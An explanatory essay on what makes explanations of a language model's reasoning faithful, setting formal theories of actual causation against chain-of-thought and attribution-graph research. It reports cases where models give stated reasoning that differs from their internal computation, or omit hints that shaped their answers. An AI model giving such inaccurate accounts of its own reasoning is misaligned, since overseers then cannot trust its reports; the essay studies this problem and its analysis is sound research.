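# Actual causation and what makes an explanation of a language model's reasoning faithful

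## Two kinds of explanation and the but-for test

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each based on the text so far. An explanation of why a model gave a particular answer can come from two main sources. The model can write out its reasoning before it answers, or researchers can trace the numerical activity inside the network and draw a graph of the parts that contributed to the output. Researchers call either kind of explanation *faithful* when it describes what really produced the answer, not just when it sounds right.

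"What really produced the answer" refers to the cause of one model's answer to one question on a single occasion. Philosophers and computer scientists study this kind of cause under the name *actual causation*. Their standard examples, such as rocks thrown at windows or a patient who dies of an overdose before a fatal disease can kill her, raise difficulties that also occur inside language models.

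### Written reasoning and attribution graphs

A *chain of thought* is the reasoning text a model writes before its answer, and its sentences are its *steps*. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The model writes that it needs the third side, applies Pythagoras' theorem to get 13 cm, adds the three lengths and answers 30 cm. These steps can influence the answer, because the model processes its own text as it writes, but the answer doesn't have to depend on them. So the steps may or may not record how the model got to 30, though readers will naturally assume they do because they look like a student's working.

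An *attribution graph* describes what happens inside the network on one prompt. Its nodes are *features*, patterns of internal activity that researchers can often label with a concept, and its arrows mark which features contributed to which others and to the output. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, drew such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by Anthropic. Given a sentence that begins "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model continues with "Austin", without writing down any intermediate steps. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to make "Austin" a more likely output. To test the graph, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features that they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered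 "Sacramento". They also found that a more direct route to the answer operated alongside the two-step one.

A model's account of its reasoning can differ from its internal activity. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which Haiku added 36 and 59. Internally, the model combined features that do arithmetic with others that work like a lookup table for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When the researchers asked how it had found the sum, it described the schoolbook method of adding digit by digit and carrying the one.

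### Plausibility and faithfulness

The schoolbook account is plausible, but it leaves out much of what happened. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, made the distinction between plausibility and faithfulness central to the field. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation that the judge believes. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, that may be the worst case, because the judge has no reason to look further.

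Jacovi and Goldberg therefore hold that nobody can assess an explanation's faithfulness by whether it seems sensible. A person who could would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Nor does an explanation's usefulness show that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because the silly-looking highlights would warn them about wrong answers, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model decided.

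They also hold that faithfulness comes in degrees. Any explanation simplifies, so a critic who looks long enough will find an input on which it diverges from what the model did. They therefore want measures of *how* faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs, down to a single input. This seems right as advice to people who build explanation methods, but it doesn't specify what an explanation of a single answer has to get right to score well. In a later paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg called the requirement of faithfulness vague and incomplete and restated it as accurate attribution of causality to the model. That is an improvement if someone can say what causality means in a single case.

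### One word for several properties

In current papers the word "faithful" covers at least three different properties.

Some authors mean that the answer *depends on the text*. *LIFT* (2025), a method for training models to reason more faithfully, defines the faithfulness of a step by changing that step and measuring how much less probable the answer becomes:

log p(answer | question, original steps) − log p(answer | question, steps with this one changed)

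A large drop counts as high faithfulness. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) likewise requires that changing the justification change the prediction. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes two forms of dependence: whether a model needs its chain, and whether a wrong chain constrains what the model writes next. A model might answer just as well without its reasoning text and still follow an error in that text to a wrong answer.

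Other authors use "faithful" to mean that the text *mentions the influences* on the answer. Researchers usually test this by planting a hint in the question, such as a remark that a professor favours option A. They then select the cases in which the hint changed the answer and check whether the chain of thought acknowledges it. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, scored each of 10,276 such cases from twelve models in three ways. A search for set phrases classed 74.4% of the chains as faithful. Adding a panel of language-model judges for the chains that the search had missed raised the figure to 82.6%. A separate judge, which had to decide whether the hint served as a *reason* for the answer, classed 69.7% as faithful. For hints that appeal to someone's opinion, the panel method gave 97.3% and the stricter judge 53.9%.

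In research on network internals, "faithful" often means that a sub-network reproduces the output. Researchers pick out a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that they think carries out a task. They then replace the activity of everything else with its average value and measure how much of the model's performance survives. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes one project in which the circuits the researchers actually interpreted reached a faithfulness of 0.21, where 1 would mean that the circuit does as well as the whole model. A high score would show that the circuit can produce the output, but concluding that the full model produced it in the same way requires a further assumption. Jacovi and Goldberg identify the usual one, which is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason alike. They report this assumption without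 endorsing it, and ordinary arithmetic gives reason to doubt it, since two pupils can get the same sum by different methods.

In practice, a chain can have one of these properties without the other. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) gave hints to three fairly small models and found that at least 80% of the chains were unfaithful by the mention standard. They then replaced each of the unfaithful chains with three dots. In many settings the answer changed more than 20% of the time, and in one it changed 60% of the time, so those answers had depended on chains that failed the mention standard. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that many such chains are incomplete rather than unfaithful. Human explanations are incomplete too. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of research on how people explain things, Miller (2018) found that people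 rarely expect the complete cause of an event and usually settle for one or two causes selected from many.

All three properties are stand-ins for a claim about what caused what. To compare them, one needs a way to state causal claims exactly.

### Structural causal models and the but-for test

A *structural causal model* is a set of variables with an equation for each that says how others fix its value. Some variables simply receive their values from outside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill, which a slightly trimmed version can describe in two equations:

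Flame = Gas level × Igniter
Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

The gas level runs from 0 (off) to 3 (high). The igniter is 1 if someone presses it and 0 otherwise, and "Meat on" is 1 if the meat is on the grill and 0 otherwise. If the gas is on high, someone presses the igniter and the meat is on the grill, then the flame is 3 and the meat comes out at 3 (well done).

An *intervention* sets a variable to a chosen value from outside and lets the variables that depend on it change accordingly. To intervene on the flame, we replace its equation with "Flame = 1" and leave the other equation alone. The meat now comes out rare, but the gas level stays at 3, because an intervention affects only what depends on the variable being set. Lindsey and colleagues intervened in this sense when they swapped Texas for California inside Haiku. Deleting a step from a chain of thought and letting the model continue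 is also an intervention.

The *but-for test* asks whether the outcome would have been different if the candidate cause alone had been different. Lawyers have long used it. The US Supreme Court's *Bostock v. Clayton Cty*, a 2020 decision on employment discrimination, describes it as an instruction to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". Setting the igniter to 0 leaves the meat raw, so pressing the igniter was a but-for cause of the meal. Turning on the gas and putting the meat on the grill were also but-for causes. As the Court remarked, events often have several.

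### What generally matters and what mattered this time

The but-for test concerns a particular event, such as the evening at the grill, but much causal knowledge is general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) contrasts "the drought caused the famine", a claim about one drought and one famine, with "drowsy driving causes crashes", a claim about drowsy driving in general. The general claim can be true even if a particular drowsy driver got home safely, or crashed because of a burst tyre.

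Research on the insides of language models mostly yields general claims. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026), for example, measures how far each attention head (a component that moves information between positions in the text) pushes the model towards the right answer, and averages the result over prompts from many datasets. We can learn little about any one prompt from such an average. Suppose a component's average effect over 100 inputs is 0.5, on a scale where 1 means that it determines the output. Mechanistic Validity's *A11 — Actual Causation (Halpern-Pearl)*, part of an online guide to testing claims about network components, points out that two very different mechanisms fit this number. The component may contribute about 0.5 on every input, or it may be decisive on 50 inputs and irrelevant on the other 50. In the second case, an explanation that credits the component will be wrong for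 half the inputs, and we can't tell which half from the average.

The problem is familiar in medicine. *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects* (2020) describes a hypothetical drug that cures 70% of patients and makes the other 30% much worse. Its average effect is good despite the harm to those 30%.

A faithful explanation of an answer has to be about the *run* that led to it, meaning one pass of a model from a particular question to a particular answer, including any reasoning text on the way. Some methods explain individual runs. For example, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, write a structural causal model for the steps of one specific chain. By default, they remove the steps one at a time and estimate each step's importance from the change in the probability of what follows. This is a graded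 form of the but-for test, correctly applied to a single run, but it can still go wrong.

### A sum with too many causes

Suppose a model has to add 36 and 59. It writes two steps and then answers 95:

- *Step 1:* 36 + 60 is 96, and one less is 95.
- *Step 2:* 30 + 50 is 80 and 6 + 9 is 15, which makes 95.

Each step alone contains enough information to determine the answer. The model may also be able to produce the sum without written steps, as Haiku did. Let S₁ and S₂ be 1 if the corresponding step supplies the total, M be 1 if the network's internal arithmetic supplies it, and A be 1 if the answer is 95. "Max" is 1 if any of the listed variables is 1. At least four sets of equations fit what the reader sees.

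| How the run works | Equations | Answer without either one of the steps | Answer without both steps | What produced the 95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | A = max(S₁, S₂); M = 0 | 95 | not 95 | the two steps |
| Text ignored | A = M; M = 1 | 95 | 95 | the internal sum |
| All together | A = max(S₁, S₂, M); M = 1 | 95 | 95 | the steps and the internal sum |
| Standby | A = max(S₁, S₂, M); M = 1 only if S₁ = S₂ = 0 | 95 | 95 | the two steps |

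If step 1 is removed, the answer is still 95, because step 2 or the internal sum supplies it. The same happens if step 2 is removed instead. So by the but-for test, neither step caused the answer on any of the four runs. That result is correct when the model ignores its text, but wrong on the text-only run, where the total came only from the steps. On the all-together run, the internal sum fails the test too, so none of the three appears to have caused the answer.

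Several of the definitions above have the same flaw. *LIFT* would give both steps a score of about zero on all four runs, and so would removing the steps one at a time, as Wei and colleagues do. Barez and colleagues propose that a step is irrelevant if replacing it with its negation leaves the answer unchanged, which would make both steps irrelevant even where the answer came entirely from them. Jacovi and Goldberg had already observed that tests that erase parts of an input and watch the output rely on the assumption that the parts contribute independently of one another. That assumption fails in this sum because how much difference step 1 makes depends on whether step 2 is there.

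Deleting the whole chain of thought singles out the text-only run, but it can't distinguish the run where the model ignored its text from the one where the internal sum was only a backup. Both give 95 with or without the chain, even though the written reasoning produced the answer only in the second. Whether the chain of thought is a faithful explanation depends on this difference, so assessing faithfulness requires a definition of "cause" that distinguishes the two runs and a way to apply that definition to a real network.

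## Formal definitions of actual causation

Most modern definitions of actual causation descend from one that the philosopher David Lewis gave in *Causation* (1973), which starts from the idea behind the but-for test. As Baltimore (2011) states the theory, an event e *causally depends* on a distinct event c if and only if e would not have occurred had c not occurred. But causation can occur without this kind of dependence. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (Beckers, 2020) gives the example of an assassin in training who shoots a victim while his supervisor stands by, ready to shoot if he loses his nerve. The trainee's shot kills the victim, but the victim would have died without it. This is called *preemption*, where one cause produces the outcome and thereby stops a ready backup from doing so.

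Lewis therefore defined causation as a chain of dependences. The bullet's flight depended on the trainee's shot, and the death depended on the bullet's flight. If the bullet had vanished in mid-air, the victim would have lived, because the supervisor had seen the trainee fire and had held back. This argument requires holding the past fixed when we imagine the bullet gone. Otherwise, we could infer that the trainee never fired, in which case the supervisor would have. Interventions in a structural causal model follow the same rule, since they change only what comes later.

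Chains of dependence don't identify the cause if the backup stays ready until the outcome occurs. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, but Billy's throw was just as accurate and would have shattered it a moment later. The shattering doesn't depend even on Suzy's rock hitting the bottle, so no chain of dependences leads from her throw to the shattering. Doubts about preemption eventually led Lewis to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* calls a "fairly radical revision". In the revised theory, which Goh (2020) sets out, c influences e if altering c in various ways would have altered e in various ways, and c causes e if a chain of such influences leads from c to e. If Suzy had thrown a little harder, the bottle would have broken a little sooner, whereas a slightly different throw by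 Billy would have changed nothing.

### Three test cases

Later researchers kept the but-for idea but expressed it in structural causal models, where anyone can check a verdict by calculation. Most of the discussion relies on three small models, in which each variable is 1 if its event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

In the preemption example, ST and BT stand for Suzy's and Billy's throws, SH and BH for their rocks hitting the intact bottle, and BS for the bottle shattering.

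SH = ST
BH = BT and not SH
BS = SH or BH

Both children throw, so SH = 1, BH = 0 and BS = 1. Under the second equation, Billy's rock can't hit an intact bottle once Suzy's has hit it.

*Overdetermination.* Two fires, X1 and X2, reach a building, and each is enough to burn it down.

Y = X1 or X2

Both fires occur, so X1 = X2 = Y = 1.

*Productive Actual Causation* (Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) gives an example in which a switch S sends current through one of two circuits, and a light Y is on if either circuit carries current.

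C1 = S
C2 = not S
Y = C1 or C2

The switch is at 1, so C1 = 1, C2 = 0 and Y = 1.

The but-for test counts none of these as a cause, because the bottle would still shatter without Suzy's throw, the building would still burn with only one of the fires, and the light would still be on with the switch at 0. But most people would call Suzy's throw a cause of the shattering and say that both fires contributed to the damage, whereas the switch seems only to have determined the route to an outcome that would have happened anyway.

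### The Halpern-Pearl definitions

The most influential definition comes from the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, who published one version in 2001 and an updated one in 2005. Halpern alone published a third in 2015. All three have the same outline. An event X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets these conditions:

- **AC1:** X = x and the outcome both happened.
- **AC2:** There is another value x′ such that, with certain other variables held fixed, changing X from x to x′ prevents the outcome.
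- **AC3:** X is minimal, which means that no smaller part of it meets AC1 and AC2.

X can be one variable or several, which is why the definition needs AC3. Without it, as Halpern and Pearl point out in *Causes and Explanations*, if lighting a match caused a fire, then lighting a match and sneezing would also count as a cause.

The variables that AC2 holds fixed are called the *witness set*, and the three versions differ in which values these variables may take. The 2001 version allowed any values, including ones the variables never had. Halpern and Pearl defended this with a case in which two arsonists each drop a match, and either match would have burned down the forest on its own. The fire depends on one match only if we suppose that the other arsonist never dropped his.

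This freedom makes it too easy to find causes. If we suppose that Suzy didn't throw, the shattering depends on Billy's throw. The 2001 version therefore added a second test. The outcome must still occur when X has its actual value and the witnesses have their chosen values, even if we reset any of the remaining variables to their actual values. Billy's throw fails this test because, if we suppose that Suzy didn't throw and reset BH to its actual value of 0, the bottle stays whole even though Billy threw.

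The 2005 update dealt with a further counterexample, which Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, credits to Hopkins and Pearl. Two gunmen, B and C, could each kill a prisoner. C needs no help, but B can do it only if a third man, A, has loaded the gun for him. With D for the prisoner's death, the equation is:

D = (A and B) or C

Suppose A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, and C shoots the prisoner, so A = 1, B = 0, C = 1 and the prisoner dies (D = 1). If we set B to 1 and C to 0, the death depends on A, so the original definition counts loading a gun that nobody fired as a cause of death. The updated definition requires that the outcome still occur when only some of the witness variables are set to their chosen values. If we set C to 0 but leave B at 0, the prisoner lives although A loaded the gun, so A is no longer a cause.

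The 2015 version is simpler. Witnesses may be held only at the values they really had:

**AC2 (modified):** There is a set of variables W and another value x′ of X such that setting X to x′ while holding W at its actual values prevents the outcome.

The second test is now redundant, because keeping X and other variables at their real values just reproduces what happened. Halpern's motivation is that, when we argue that Suzy broke the bottle, we point to what really happened: her rock hit it and Billy's didn't.

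Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, illustrate the idea with a bank that checks the credit of male applicants and rejects everyone else outright. Alice, who has bad credit, applies for a loan and doesn't get one. We can write the policy as:

Failed check = Male and Bad credit
Loan = Male and not Failed check

If Alice were a man, she would fail the credit check and still get no loan. If she had good credit, the bank would still reject her for being a woman. So neither her gender nor her credit caused the rejection by the but-for test. But if we hold fixed the fact that she never failed a credit check and change her gender, she gets the loan. Changing her credit makes no difference, whichever actual facts we hold fixed. So her gender was the cause, which is the intuitive answer, since the bank never looked at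 her credit.

Halpern's modified definition gives these results for the three test cases:

- **Preemption:** Hold BH at 0 and set ST to 0. Then SH = 0 and BS = 0, so Suzy's throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not, because Suzy's rock breaks the bottle whatever he does, and no real values that we might hold fixed change this.
- **Overdetermination:** Set X1 to 0. The other fire really occurred, so the only value at which we may hold X2 is 1, and Y stays at 1. The first fire is therefore not a cause on its own, and neither is the second. Setting both to 0 gives Y = 0, and nothing smaller does, so the two fires together are a cause and each is *part of a cause*.
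- **Switch:** Hold C2 at 0 and set S to 0. Then C1 = 0 and Y = 0, so the position of the switch is a cause of the light being on.

On the two earlier definitions, each fire is a cause by itself. Halpern sees an advantage in the new verdict because it distinguishes a forest that burns only if lightning strikes *and* an arsonist drops a match from one that burns if either happens. The earlier definitions make the lightning and the match each a cause in both forests. On the modified definition, each is a full cause in the first forest and only part of a cause in the second. Halpern adds that what people ordinarily call causes often correspond to parts of causes in his sense.

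The result for the switch is harder to defend. As with Suzy, we hold the idle alternative fixed and remove the candidate cause, and the outcome no longer occurs. AC2 does not distinguish an event that preempted another potential cause from one that determined which of two equivalent routes was taken. The two earlier definitions have the same problem, since Halpern proves that any part of a cause under the modified definition is a cause under both of them.

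### Necessary elements of sufficient sets

Under the legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test, an event is a cause if it was a *necessary element of a sufficient set*, or in his words, "necessary for the sufficiency of a set of existing antecedent conditions". The test doesn't depend on what would have happened without the event. The fire X1 passes regardless of what the other fire would have done, because X1 alone was enough to burn the building, and removing it from the set that contains only X1 leaves an empty set, which is not sufficient.

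Beckers turned the test into a definition for structural causal models in three steps:

1. A set of variables with given values is *sufficient* for an outcome if the outcome's equation yields it whatever values the other variables take.
2. X = x is a *direct NESS-cause* of an outcome if it belongs to a set of conditions that really held, that was sufficient for the outcome, and that would not have been sufficient without X = x.
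3. X = x is a *NESS-cause* if a chain of direct NESS-causes leads from it to the outcome.

Suzy's throw was sufficient for her rock to hit the bottle, which was sufficient for the bottle to shatter, so her throw is a NESS-cause. Billy's throw isn't, because his rock never hit the bottle. The switch is a NESS-cause of the light through C1.

But the chain rule counts too many things as causes. Suppose Suzy hadn't thrown and Billy's rock had broken the bottle. Her failure to throw would be part of the set of conditions sufficient for his hit, because Billy's rock hits (BH = 1) only if Suzy's doesn't (SH = 0). By the chain rule, her *not* throwing would then have caused the shattering, a result Beckers calls unacceptable.

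Beckers and Joost Vennekens had earlier excluded such results by requiring a cause to make a difference. Their definition requires that X = x be a NESS-cause of the outcome and that some other value of X would not have been one. This excludes the switch, since either position NESS-causes the light. Unfortunately, it also excludes Suzy's throw, because if she had not thrown, her not throwing would have been a NESS-cause of the shattering by letting Billy's rock hit the bottle.

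Beckers's newer definition, *counterfactual NESS* or CNESS, compares the routes as well. X = x is a CNESS-cause if:

- it NESS-causes the outcome along some path p, and
- there is another value x′ that would not NESS-cause the outcome along p, or along any path that uses only variables from p.

Suzy's throw leads to the shattering through SH. Her not throwing would lead to it through BH, which is not on that path, so her throw affected how the bottle broke and counts as a cause. Each of the two fires also counts as a cause, because the absence of a fire doesn't help to burn anything. But as Lee and Bareinboim point out, comparing routes makes the switch count as a cause again. The current runs through C1 when S is 1 and would run through C2 if S were 0, so the switch is a CNESS-cause of the light.

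### Productive actual causation

Lee and Bareinboim proposed their own definition in May 2026 to keep Suzy's throw while excluding the switch. A variable's value X = x causes Y = y if there is another value x′ and a witness set W that together meet three conditions:

- **Dependence:** Setting X to x′ and the witnesses to chosen values changes Y. No smaller part of this combined change could do so, whatever values the witnesses took.
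- **Production:** A path leads from X to Y, and every variable on the way both changes under the intervention and is itself a cause of Y = y by this same definition. If X affects Y directly, there is nothing on the way to check.
- **Asymmetry:** If X had been x′, that value would not itself have met the dependence and production conditions for Y = y.

Witnesses can be set to values they did not actually have, as in the 2001 and 2005 definitions. But a variable can be a witness only if changing X alone would not change its value.

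This restriction excludes the switch as a cause. Moving S changes both C1 and C2, so neither can be a witness. Only the plain but-for test remains, and the switch fails it.

In the preemption case, Billy's throw BT is the only variable that Suzy's throw doesn't affect. The bottle stays whole if we set both throws to 0 but shatters if we set only one to 0, so the dependence condition holds. The path runs through SH, which changes from 1 to 0 and is itself a cause of the shattering, so the production condition holds too. If Suzy had not thrown, changing that to a throw would break the bottle whatever Billy did, so the shattering doesn't depend on her not throwing. The asymmetry condition therefore also holds, and her throw is a cause of the shattering.

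Billy's throw meets the dependence condition, with Suzy's hit set to 0 as the witness, but it fails the production condition. Its only path to the shattering runs through BH, which was actually 0 and stays 0 when we remove his throw. In the case of the two fires, the absence of either fire can serve as the witness for the other. Each fire has a direct path to the outcome, and putting a missing fire back could never save the building, so each fire is a cause by itself.

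The asymmetry condition doesn't affect the result in any of these cases. Its purpose is clearer in Lee and Bareinboim's example of a three-way selector, where each position turns on the light through a different channel. Even without the restriction on witnesses, the condition prevents the selector from counting as a cause.

### The verdicts side by side

The table gives the verdict of each definition on whether the event was a cause of the outcome.

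| Definition | Suzy's throw | Billy's throw | Each of the two fires | The switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | no | no | no | no |
| Lewis's chains (1973) | no | no | no | yes |
| Halpern-Pearl, 2001 and 2005 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Halpern-Pearl, modified (2015) | yes | no | only jointly | yes |
| NESS | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Beckers and Vennekens | no | no | yes | no |
| CNESS | yes | no | yes | yes |
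| Productive actual causation | yes | no | yes | no |

Only productive actual causation matches the usual intuitions in every column. Its verdict on the trainee assassin is less appealing. If we take it for granted that the supervisor is ready to fire, the story has these equations:

Bullet = Trainee fires
Supervisor fires = not Trainee fires
Death = Bullet or Supervisor fires

These equations are the switch's with the variables renamed. A definition that uses only the equations and the variables' values must therefore treat the two stories alike. It can count both the trainee's shot and the switch as causes, or neither. Lee and Bareinboim count neither as a cause and argue that the model omits whatever makes the stories different.

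They offer two ways to restore the trainee's shot as a cause. One is to include the killer's identity in the outcome, so that "killed by the trainee" depends on the trainee's shot in the ordinary but-for way. The other is to treat the supervisor's decision as a free act and hold it at its actual value, following a legal doctrine that a voluntary act by someone else breaks a causal chain. Both seem reasonable, but they leave the hard part of the decision to the person who writes the model instead of settling it in the definition. Halpern and Pearl had already said that every verdict is relative to a model, and verdicts on switches in particular can change with the choice of variables.

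### Dependence and production

Lee and Bareinboim attribute the disagreement over switches to a deeper one. The philosopher Ned Hall argued in 2004 that "cause" covers two concepts. One is *dependence*, which means that the effect would have been different if the cause had been. The other is *production*, which means that the cause brought about the effect through a series of intermediate events. Suzy's throw produced the shattering, although the shattering didn't depend on it.

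An effect can also depend on an event that did not help produce it. In a standard example, a fighter plane shoots down an interceptor that would have shot down a bomber, and the bomber goes on to destroy its target. The destruction depends on the fighter, since the interceptor would otherwise have stopped the bomber. Yet the fighter may have been nowhere near the target and contributed nothing to the explosion beyond removing an obstacle.

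Omissions raise the same issue. *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason* (Hitchcock, 2007) describes an assassin who poisons a victim's coffee while a bodyguard has an antidote but doesn't use it. The death depends equally on the poisoning and the bodyguard's inaction, but the two seem to play different roles. According to Hitchcock, Lewis counted omissions as genuine causes, others deny that they are causes at all, and Hall gave them a kind of secondary status.

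The production condition in Lee and Bareinboim's definition doesn't settle this dispute. It requires a path on which every variable is a cause, but it doesn't require anything physical to travel along that path. The fighter therefore counts as a cause of the target's destruction, and a gardener's failure to water a plant counts as a cause of its death. Someone who thinks of production as a physical process would want a stricter condition.

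A single definition of actual causation may never satisfy everyone. Hitchcock suspects that our judgments about particular causes reflect several conflicting considerations rather than one coherent concept. If he is right, matching our judgments on every standard example is only weak evidence for a definition, because the examples may not all concern the same thing.

### What is normal

One of those considerations is what we expect to happen. Suppose that the assassin has a change of heart and leaves the coffee alone, but the bodyguard adds the antidote anyway. The victim survives. With A for poison, B for antidote and V for survival, the equation is:

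V = (not A) or B

The antidote and the absence of poison were each enough for survival, so this case has the same structure as the two fires. The antidote caused the survival under the earlier Halpern-Pearl definitions and was part of a cause under the modified one. But most people would say the antidote did nothing, because there was no poison to neutralise.

Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, concluded from such cases that "there must be more to causality than just the structural equations", and proposed adding a theory of what is normal. In a later version by Halpern and Hitchcock, a witness counts only if the imagined situation is at least as normal as the real one. To make survival depend on the antidote, we have to imagine that the assassin did poison the coffee and the bodyguard did nothing. That situation is arguably not as normal as what happened, so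 it can't serve as a witness, and the antidote no longer counts as a cause.

Hitchcock had used normality differently. He distinguishes a variable's *default* value, which we would expect without any information about intervening causes, from its *deviant* values. A network that connects a cause to its effect is *self-contained* if every variable in it takes its default value when all the variables that feed it from within the network are at their defaults. He proposes that people's causal judgments follow the but-for test in self-contained networks and depart from it in others, such as one with a backup that acts when the main cause is absent. For example, if the trainee does nothing, which is the default, the supervisor fires, which is deviant. The same idea explains why the poisoner and the idle bodyguard seem different. Without poison the victim lives, so the link from poison to death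 needs no outside explanation. The bodyguard's inaction leads to death only because somebody else supplied the poison.

Halpern also uses normality to deal with switches. To make the light depend on the switch, we had to imagine that the switch pointed to the second circuit and the circuit still carried no current. That situation is less normal than the real one, so we may disregard it. But to make the shattering depend on Suzy's throw, we had to imagine that Billy threw accurately and his rock still failed to hit the bottle, which isn't very normal either. To count Suzy's throw as a cause but not the switch, we would need to rank a failed throw as more normal than a dead circuit. Perhaps we should, since people miss more often than wires fail. But then the verdicts come from our knowledge of people and wires rather than from the causal structure.

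Lee and Bareinboim therefore treat normality as a separate layer that anyone can add to a structural definition. Language models provide a further reason to keep it separate. Hitchcock's rules of thumb are that temporary events tend to be deviant and that, for human actions, moving is deviant and staying still is the default, but it's hard to see what the corresponding default would be for the value of one component inside a network.

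### Agreed and contested verdicts

Despite the dispute over switches, the formal definitions agree on several points. One is that every but-for cause is a cause, which Halpern proves for all three Halpern-Pearl versions and Beckers proves for both NESS and CNESS. Philosophers who reject this mostly have omissions and preventions in mind. The definitions also generally count Suzy's throw as a cause and Billy's as not one, provided that the model records whose rock hit the bottle. Among the structural definitions in the table, only Beckers and Vennekens's gives a different answer, which Beckers regards as a mistake. When two events were each enough for an outcome, the definitions give both some credit for it.

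Whether each fire is a cause or only part of one is partly a matter of vocabulary, but the definitions disagree in substance when contributions are unequal. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, imagines that Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison and Julie gives him a whole one. Under the 2001 and 2005 definitions, Jane is a cause of Bob's death. Under NESS and the modified definition, she isn't part of a cause, because Julie's dose was enough and Jane's alone was not. But if Julie's only alternative was to give half a dose, Jane becomes part of a cause. Dyrkolbotn objects that Jane's role shouldn't depend on options Julie never took. He would count Jane as a contributor in either case, which seems the better answer if the aim is to report everything that went into an outcome.

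The agreed verdicts are enough to distinguish the four possible runs of the model that added 36 and 59 in two written steps, perhaps with an internal sum M. Under the modified definition, the two steps are jointly a cause of the answer 95 on the text-only run. On the run where the model ignored its text, M alone is the cause. On the run where the steps and M acted together, all three are jointly a cause. On the standby run, M would have supplied the total only if both steps had been missing, so its actual value was 0. The definition lets us hold M at 0 while removing both steps, and the answer is then no longer 95, so the steps are jointly a cause. Under CNESS and productive actual causation, each contributor counts as a separate cause, but the contributors are the same on every run.

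Deleting the written reasoning while holding the internal sum at its actual value therefore distinguishes the standby run from the one where the model ignored its text, which deletion alone couldn't do. On a real network, an experimenter could run this test only after finding the internal sum and a way to stop it from switching on.

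## Describing one run as a causal system

We could judge the four ways of adding 36 and 59 because we had written their equations ourselves, but a real run doesn't come with equations. To test whether a step caused the answer, an experimenter has to choose which parts of the run to treat as variables, what to replace the step with, and how to handle the text after it. These choices can affect whether the step counts as a cause.

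### Choosing the variables

The coarsest choice is to treat the whole chain of thought as one variable between the question and the answer. This can show whether the answer depended on the chain at all but, as *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) points out, not how that dependence is spread among the steps. At the other extreme, every token could be a variable. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied chains that averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. They chose sentences as the unit because a sentence is more coherent than a token and less likely than a paragraph to mix several steps.

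Variables can also be inside the network. An *activation* is the numerical value of an internal part of the network during a run, and *activation patching* replaces an activation in one run with its value from another. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) applies this method to single tokens of a written calculation, such as an equals sign or an intermediate result. It inserts their activations into a run where the model answers without written reasoning, to find which activations carry enough information to recover the right answer.

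The text of a step and its activations are different variables, and testing them can give different results. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, chains of lookups among made-up names. For each step, they chose a different name and predicted the final answer that would follow from it. The model gave the predicted answer in 88.2% of cases when they changed the name in the text, and in 76.9% when they left the text alone and patched the activations at the same words in layer 8 of 36. By layer 20, the patch had no effect.

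Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that editing the text overstates how much the steps matter. That follows only if the activations at layer 8 are the right variable. Patching them leaves the original name available to the layers below, so the model may still be using it, and this could account for part of the gap.

### Choosing the alternative

Deleting a step is the simplest change, but many experimenters replace it instead. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* gives the example of a step in which someone with 5 apples buys 3 more. In the edited step, they buy 7 more, which makes 12 apples instead of 8. The model may continue with 12, correct the 7 back to 3, or continue with 8 as if nothing had changed. The last two lead to the same final answer, although a model that corrects the error has evidently processed the step.

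Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, uses a structural causal model in which each reasoning step is a function of the question and the earlier steps, plus random noise. Khanzadeh inverted the logic of the first step in reasoning by an agent based on GPT-4o, let the agent regenerate everything after it, and compared the new answer with the original. In 77% of 30 audited chains the answer stayed nearly the same, which Khanzadeh counts as proof that the reasoning was theatre. One agent, made to start by denying that humans cause climate change, still reached its original answer. But Khanzadeh also reports that the agent often identified the contradiction in later steps and reverted to what it had learned in training. An agent that rejects a false premise may still have relied on the true one in the original run.

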